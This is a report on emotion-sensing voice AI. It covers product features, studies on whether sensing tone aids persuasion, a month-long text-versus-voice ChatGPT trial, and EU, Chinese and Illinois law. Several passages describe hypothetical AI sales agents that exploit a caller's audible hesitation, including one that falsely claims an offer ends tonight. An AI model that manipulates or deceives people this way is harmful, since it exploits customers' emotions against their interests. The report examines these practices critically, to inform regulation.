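A developer can only turn the setting on or off, and cannot make it respond to doubt but ignore anger. The guide does not describe any emotion score sent to the developer, who gets the spoken reply and, on request, transcripts of both sides of the conversation.

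The availability of affective dialog has varied between models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* told developers to remove the setting from their code because that model did not yet support it. In September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Live and a version with more background reasoning. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) calls them the company's most advanced live dialogue models. The current guide recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for most voice agents and describes affective dialog again, but its comparison of the models doesn't show which ones support it, so a researcher would have to check before relying on the setting.

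Assuming it works, the setting would allow a useful three-way comparison with one model and one choice of voice:

| Version | What the model receives | Affective dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The caller's words as text | Off |
| Audio, setting off | The caller's speech | Off |
| Audio, setting on | The caller's speech | On |

Comparing the two audio versions would measure the effect of the setting but not of emotion sensing as a whole, because the model still receives vocal cues when the setting is off. The setting might change the model's delivery as well as its words. A researcher could separate these effects by having another synthesizer read the transcript of every reply in a constant voice. The comparison would still need a borrowed-signals arm.

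Developers can also adjust how readily the system decides that someone has started or stopped speaking, which affects the emotional cues available to it. If the system treats a short silence as the end of a turn, it may begin its next argument while a hesitant caller is still working up to her objection.

Google's models can produce explicit emotion labels too, when a developer asks for them. A talk at the developer conference AI Engineer Europe 2026 showed a template in which a model transcribes a recording and labels each segment happy, sad, angry or neutral. According to the talk's notes, an answer in the right format can still be wrong. The template also has no label for doubt, so a reluctant "sure" would probably be labeled "neutral".

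### OpenAI's GPT-Live

OpenAI launched GPT-Live on 8 July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*) and made it available to outside developers in September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* advertises telephone support, custom voices and better instruction following, so a company can now use the model for sales calls. None of these features gives the developer an emotion score.

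The model does respond to timing. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live*, it can say "uh-huh" or make similar short sounds to show attention while the user talks, or stay silent when someone needs time to think. But it could wait for the caller's "I suppose so" and then ask for her signature without inferring that she has doubts. In Mangla's benchmark, neither OpenAI system gained more from hearing a call than the words alone would explain.

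A developer could instruct GPT-Live to ask a question whenever a caller sounds reluctant. But if the model didn't ask one, it would be hard to tell without an emotion score whether it had failed to detect the reluctance or had detected it and not followed the instruction.

OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying could rule out the call about the city-centre charge if a campaign group ran it. They would not cover a call selling insurance, even if the software used a customer's hesitation in the same way, because they depend on the purpose of the call.

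### Call-centre software

Some call-centre products advise the human agent instead of speaking to the customer. Cogito designed its software to analyse both speakers' voices during a call and show the agent prompts, such as to slow down or express empathy. This is closer to emotion scoring than to a model's implicit response to tone, but the agent decides how to act on the prompts.

That makes the effect of sensing the customer even harder to isolate. An agent who talks more slowly may sell more because she is easier to follow, whatever the customer is feeling. A trial would have to compare prompts based on the customer's voice with prompts based only on the agent's own speech, or with prompts at random times.

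### Evidence on detection, liking and persuasion

Makers of emotion-aware voice products may claim that the products detect emotion, that users like them more, or that they change what people believe or buy. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Emotion detection has the most evidence from outside the companies, and the tests described earlier gave mixed results. In *VocalAffectBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Hume product both beat chance but got more than half of the clips wrong. That accuracy is well below what the word "understand" in Google Cloud's description suggests.

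Some evidence also suggests that users like these systems. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Live came second in the Speech Agent Arena rankings. But the ranking compares whole systems, so a model can do well because it is quick or sounds pleasant. The other scores in Google's announcement were for reasoning, completing tasks and general conversation quality, and none isolated the effect of sensing emotion.

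Users' ratings may also reflect who chose to use a product. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then were randomly assigned to type to one or the other for five minutes. The AI received better ratings than the human partners only from people who had chosen it, although a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic for both groups. A company that offers an emotion-aware voice as an option and surveys the people who switch it on can therefore expect good ratings even if the sensing has no effect.

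The same experiments showed that a short conversation can change what people want from a product. Of those who had talked with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI for a similar conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The AI received no audio, so the effect did not require emotion sensing. The effect was also limited to whether people would use an AI again, a much narrower matter than their politics or spending.

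The claim that these products change users' beliefs and purchases has the least support. OpenAI's 2024 experiment showed that a voice model could shift party preferences, at least briefly, but didn't test whether sensing emotion contributed. The evidence for current products consists of Hume's revenue projection and praise from business customers such as Salesforce, which ETV Bharat mentions. This suggests that companies want the products but doesn't show that the products persuade the companies' customers.

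Even a vendor's real sales figures would need a control group to show that emotion sensing increased sales. Suppose an insurer's old phone system made a sale on 4% of 2,000 calls, and its new emotion-aware system made one on 5% of the next 2,000. The vendor could accurately advertise a 25% increase, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so chance could account for all of it. If the difference held over many more calls, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the new system might still have sold more because of a better language model, a more pleasant voice or a different list of customers.

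### Four weeks of ChatGPT by text or voice

The 28-day ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), provides data on the related question of what people reveal to a voice product. The trial was only partly independent of ChatGPT's maker, because the research team came from both the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

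The researchers analysed 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Almost 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. The text group used ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to behave more professionally in the neutral voice condition and to be more responsive and expressive in the engaging one. These instructions changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded.

The trial's four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. At the same daily usage, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, and had less problematic use. These advantages disappeared with heavy use, and people who used the neutral voice a lot socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

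Despite the random assignment, adjusting for usage makes these comparisons less reliable. The voice groups spent more time with ChatGPT, so the adjustment removes part of the medium's effect. It can also introduce bias because, at six minutes of use a day, it compares unusually keen text users with roughly average users of the engaging voice.

#### More disclosure in text

Fang and colleagues had a language model score every conversation for the participant's self-disclosure of facts, thoughts and feelings. People revealed more in text than with either voice. They revealed more overall to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but about as much about their feelings. Text users also showed more signs of emotional engagement, such as sharing problems and seeking support.

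The researchers suggest that typing is more private than speaking, especially in public. They did not record where people were when they used ChatGPT, so they could not test this. Another possibility is that ChatGPT itself behaved differently:

| Average per participant | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Empathetic replies | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
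| Replies that validated the user's feelings | 15.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

ChatGPT's replies were most empathetic in text, where it also "disclosed" more about itself, to about the same degree as the participants did. This may have led people to open up. The reverse is equally possible, since someone who types out a personal problem gives the model more occasion for empathetic replies.

Interruptions may also have mattered. Automated classifiers flagged 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% in text. Fang and colleagues think this may be because the voice system sometimes cut people off before they finished forming a thought. If so, the gap in disclosure may be smaller with a newer model such as GPT-Live, which can stay silent while someone thinks.

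The disclosure result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the scoring method was originally meant for human judges. The scores also depended on the content of the conversation, so "I'm fine" said in a shaky voice would probably have counted as disclosing nothing, although a system that could hear the voice might have learned a good deal from it.

### What voice adds and what it may lose

For a persuader, the finding means that moving from text to voice can add vocal cues and remove useful words at the same time. The formula for acoustic surplus compares audio with a transcript of the same speech, so it leaves out the second effect. A fuller comparison is:

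V = [I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)] − [I(W; Y) − I(T; Y)]

As before, A is the audio, T is its transcript and Y is the outcome to predict. W is what the person would have written if she had typed. The first bracket is the acoustic surplus, and the second is the information lost because she spoke instead of typing. T cancels out, so V is the information in the audio minus the information in the typed version.

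Suppose a system that chats with people by text can identify their main objection to a city-centre charge 60% of the time. When people speak instead, they explain less, and a system with only a transcript identifies the objection 50% of the time. Adding the audio raises this to 57%. An experiment that compared the voice system with and without audio would correctly find that audio helped, but a campaign would still have learned more by using text chat.

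In the four-arm trial, lost disclosure would show up as a smaller effect in the transcript arm than in the text arm. It would not bias the comparison between the transcript and audio arms, because participants speak in both. But it means that a positive result from that comparison would not be enough to justify choosing voice over text.

The loss may be small in practice. People who are reluctant to tell a chatbot about their loneliness may be willing to complain about a traffic charge. Jain and Wang found that spoken debates were wordier than written ones, which suggests that people don't become less talkative in general. Since personal information added so little in the large UK experiments, losing some of it might make a persuader only slightly less effective, though the participants could also type out their reasons.

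The one clear advantage of voice in the ChatGPT trial was that people used it for longer. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day with the engaging voice than with text, or about 51 more minutes over four weeks. The extra time could help a companion app persuade users if it returned to the same subject every day, but it would matter less on a single sales call. Listening is also slower than reading, so some of the extra time would be spent taking in the same amount of material.

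The trial did not measure persuasion or vary whether ChatGPT could hear the user's tone. Fang and colleagues used emotion-recognition software on the chatbot's speech, not the user's, to confirm that the engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* is a later paper, but it uses the same month-long trial, so it can't confirm the disclosure pattern. It also reports that participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people toward AI over the four weeks, but only when their conversations with ChatGPT had turned personal. If people reveal less aloud, a voice product might build this kind of attachment more slowly than a text chatbot, even if it detects their emotions better.

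A new experiment could test this by giving the text and voice versions the same instructions and having everyone talk in private. Participants could then rate how much they had revealed, including anything they felt their tone had given away. To study persuasion, the researchers should also ask participants afterwards to list their objections, then check how many had come up in the conversation.

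## Legal limits on reading emotion from the voice

A company in the European Union may sell by phone using software that detects hesitation in a customer's voice and changes the offer in response. The company must tell the customer that the software is reading their emotions, and must comply with data protection and consumer law. Stricter rules for such software start in December 2027. The EU's rules on emotion recognition do not apply to sales by typed chat if the software infers doubt only from the customer's words.

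These rules come from the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission publishes non-binding guidelines on how to apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

### Why a pause counts and typed words do not

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), these characteristics include the voice and the rhythm of a person's typing, but not the content of what they write. A text chat can therefore fall on either side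 of the line:

| What the system uses to infer doubt | Emotion recognition system? |
|---|---|
| Typed words | No |
| Typing rhythm | Yes |
| Transcript of speech, words only | Probably not |
| Transcript with the length of each pause | Probably |
| Tone, pitch and loudness | Yes |

The answers marked "probably" are inferences from the Commission's examples. A pause before speaking is much like a pause between keystrokes, so a developer who adds pause lengths to a transcript probably brings the system under the Act.

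Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes the "mere detection" of readily apparent expressions from emotion recognition unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. For example, software could detect that a caller is whispering and turn up the volume on the line without recognizing emotion, but it would be recognizing emotion if it inferred from the whisper that she was embarrassed.

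The recital's list of emotions includes embarrassment and satisfaction but not doubt, though the list is not exhaustive and the Commission reads it broadly. The definition also covers intentions, so it probably applies to a system that predicts from a caller's voice that she is about to refuse. The Act would probably still cover the system if it were trained on what callers did next instead of on emotion labels.

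It is less certain that every measurement of a voice is biometric data. Under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission therefore reads it as broader. But under the Act's Recital 14, the term should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's definition. A company could argue that a 1.2-second pause identifies nobody and is therefore not biometric data. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the emotion rules better, since a system can intrude on someone's feelings without knowing who they are.

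The word "purpose" also creates uncertainty, particularly for speech-to-speech models. A product that reports a doubt score clearly has the purpose of inferring emotion, whereas a general voice model may respond to tone without anyone asking it to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI companions qualify only if their intended use includes recognizing emotion from biometric data such as a voice call. A company's advertising could therefore matter, because a claim that its model understands users' emotional expressions would be evidence of such a purpose, even if the model performed poorly on emotion tests.

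The emotion rules cover an automated caller that detects emotion in a person's voice, but not a chatbot that exploits the personal information that users type, even though the chatbot may be more persuasive. People told ChatGPT more about themselves in text than aloud, and text systems have persuaded people without any vocal cues.

### The hesitating customer

Suppose a broadband company's automated agent phones a customer and offers her a contract for €40 a month. She pauses, then says "I suppose that's all right" in a flat voice. The agent infers that she is reluctant and lowers the price to €34. A customer who agreed briskly would pay €72 more a year for the same service.

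#### Manipulation

The Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

This ban almost certainly does not cover the discount, because the customer who receives it knows the new price and gains from it. The brisk customer might find the difference unfair, but nobody has impaired her ability to decide.

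Now suppose that the agent responds to the pause by falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight. This is deceptive, but if the customer can cancel the contract cheaply, the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply. General consumer law is more useful here. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time to rush the customer's decision, and it does not require proof of significant harm.

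The harm condition is easier to meet if a lender's agent detects desperation in a customer's voice and uses a false deadline to sell them a loan they can't repay. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban could protect someone in severe debt, but it doesn't list momentary doubt or grief, the states a voice system would be trying to detect.

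The manipulation ban covers a system's objective as well as its effect, so an authority does not have to prove that emotion sensing made the agent more persuasive. Instructions to frighten hesitant callers could serve as evidence of that objective. The authority would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

#### Work and education

The Act also bans inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, the Commission says a call centre may track its customers' anger or impatience but not its employees' anger. The ban therefore does not cover the broadband agent. Software that advises a human salesperson could fall under the ban if it also inferred the salesperson's emotions.

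Under a narrow exception, a call centre may use emotion recognition to train employees if the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

The education ban would probably cover a tutor like ITSPOKE if a European university used it in teaching, because ITSPOKE inferred uncertainty and disengagement partly from students' voices. The Commission lists inferring students' interest and attention as a prohibited use. It would let people use an emotion-sensing language app on their own, but would not let a school require it. Tutors like ITSPOKE provided some of the best evidence that responding to doubt helps people, but the EU now largely forbids using them in education.

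#### High-risk requirements

Emotion recognition systems that are not banned are "high-risk". The Commission's draft includes a call-centre system, much like the broadband agent, that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to judge their satisfaction or decide when to transfer them to a person. Such a system qualifies even if it does not identify the customer.

High-risk products are allowed, but their developers and the companies using them have duties that include managing risks, keeping records, testing accuracy and providing human oversight. The broadband agent's developer would have to document how often the agent mistakes a slow speaker for a reluctant one, which today's buyers may have no way of knowing.

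The law firm Jones Day, in its summary *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expected the Commission to publish the final guidelines before these duties apply. Authorities are likely to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

#### What the company must tell the customer

Since August 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition has had to inform the people exposed to it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty applies whether the analysis happens live or afterwards. The company can give the notice orally, but no later than the first exposure, which on a phone call means before the software starts analysing the customer's voice. A separate rule requires developers to design AI agents so that customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

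The notice that the EU AI Act requires for emotion recognition can be brief. A company need not explain why it is reading a listener's emotions, so it could leave out that it may lower the price if she hesitates. Data protection law, however, may require it to disclose that purpose. The European Commission also stresses that giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

Telling customers that a system is sensing their emotions could make the sensing less useful. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot sharply reduced purchases in the Chinese loan-renewal experiment. Customers who are told about emotion sensing might also guard their voices, or hesitate deliberately in the hope of a discount. A trial of emotion sensing for the European market should therefore include the notice in every arm where the system receives vocal cues.

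### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties but, as the law firm COBALT explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, left the duty to inform people in place.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect on the broadband agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unlikely to apply without significant harm |
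| Ban on emotion inference at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Does not protect customers |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Notice before the analysis starts |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | Testing, records and oversight |

According to the regulation's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. The regulation also adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, but these do not concern reading emotion from the voice.

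Some products may avoid the high-risk duties for longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for existing systems. Under the Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin generally becomes subject to them only after a significant change in its design. This gives companies a reason to release emotion-sensing products before December 2027, although voice models change so quickly that a product may not stay exempt for long.

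### China and Illinois

China's rules on human-like AI interaction apply to systems based on how they behave toward the user, regardless of which signals they measure. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that they cover services offered to the public that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in sustained emotional interaction.

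A companion app could therefore fall under the Chinese rules even if it only read text. The broadband agent probably would not, because a single sales call is hardly a sustained emotional interaction. An agent that phoned a lonely customer every evening and sometimes recommended products would be more likely to be covered.

The rules address dependence as well as manipulation. Providers must offer users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. They must not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses, as Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports. Under an earlier draft from December 2025, providers were expected to assess users' emotions and dependence so that they could intervene.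 This approach treats emotion sensing partly as a safeguard, whereas the EU treats it mainly as an intrusion.

Illinois has one of the strongest biometric privacy laws in the United States. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect certain identifiers, including a "voiceprint". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

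The Illinois law is mainly about identification. If the broadband agent measured a customer's pause and pitch without creating anything that could identify her, the company could argue that it had collected no voiceprint. But what counts as a voiceprint is unsettled. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed which alleged that McDonald's automated drive-through ordering software collected voiceprints by analyzing features such as pitch and volume. The judge did not decide whether the allegation was true.

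If the law applies, it protects the customer more than the EU's notice does, because she has to agree before the company collects the data. Otherwise, the company has no obligations to her under it, however much the software infers about her mood.

### Enforcement

In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints (about €670,000) under the GDPR for analysing callers' emotions. The bank's software had searched recorded customer service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, and staff used the results to decide whom to call back. The authority found that the bank had not properly informed its customers, and that only their freely given, informed consent could have justified the analysis.

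The bank's aims included preventing complaints and keeping customers from leaving, so its use of the analysis was close to commercial persuasion. But the case concerned privacy, and the authority did not have to decide whether the analysis had changed anyone's behaviour.

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act. Breaking one of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The maximum for failing to inform people about emotion recognition is €15 million or 3%.

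### Specific rules or general consumer law

General consumer law may not be enough to protect someone like the hesitating customer. The agent can lower its price in response to her pause without making a false claim or applying obvious pressure. Without a notice, she can't know that her voice affected the offer, so she can't object or complain. She also can't edit a pause before the agent detects it, as she could edit a typed message before sending it.

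Specific rules can also require testing before a product harms anyone. Such testing matters if a system misreads some accents more often than others, because no individual caller could detect the pattern. The Commission cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, and its variation across cultures, as reasons for concern.

An EUobserver article objects that the Act's ban leaves out border management, healthcare and public services. It also points out that the Act's general definition covers emotions and intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission reads the two as consistent, but a court could disagree.

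The argument for relying on general law is that harm depends on what a company does with an inference, not on its source. A false deadline is equally deceptive whether a hesitant voice or a typed "I'm not sure" triggers it. Rules about sensors can also burden helpful uses. Under the Commission's draft, software that transfers angry callers to a human is high-risk, but a text chatbot that exploits a customer's stated fears is not high-risk merely for reading them.

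The lack of evidence that emotion sensing increases persuasion weakens the case for special limits on manipulation by voice, but not the case for requiring notice. Someone can reasonably object to a company analysing her mood even if the analysis never leads to a sale. The notice required by the EU would be more useful if companies also had to disclose what they do with the result, since a customer who knew that hesitation could lower the price would be better able to bargain. A rule against using signs of distress to push people into harmful purchases would protect people from manipulation whether they speak or type.
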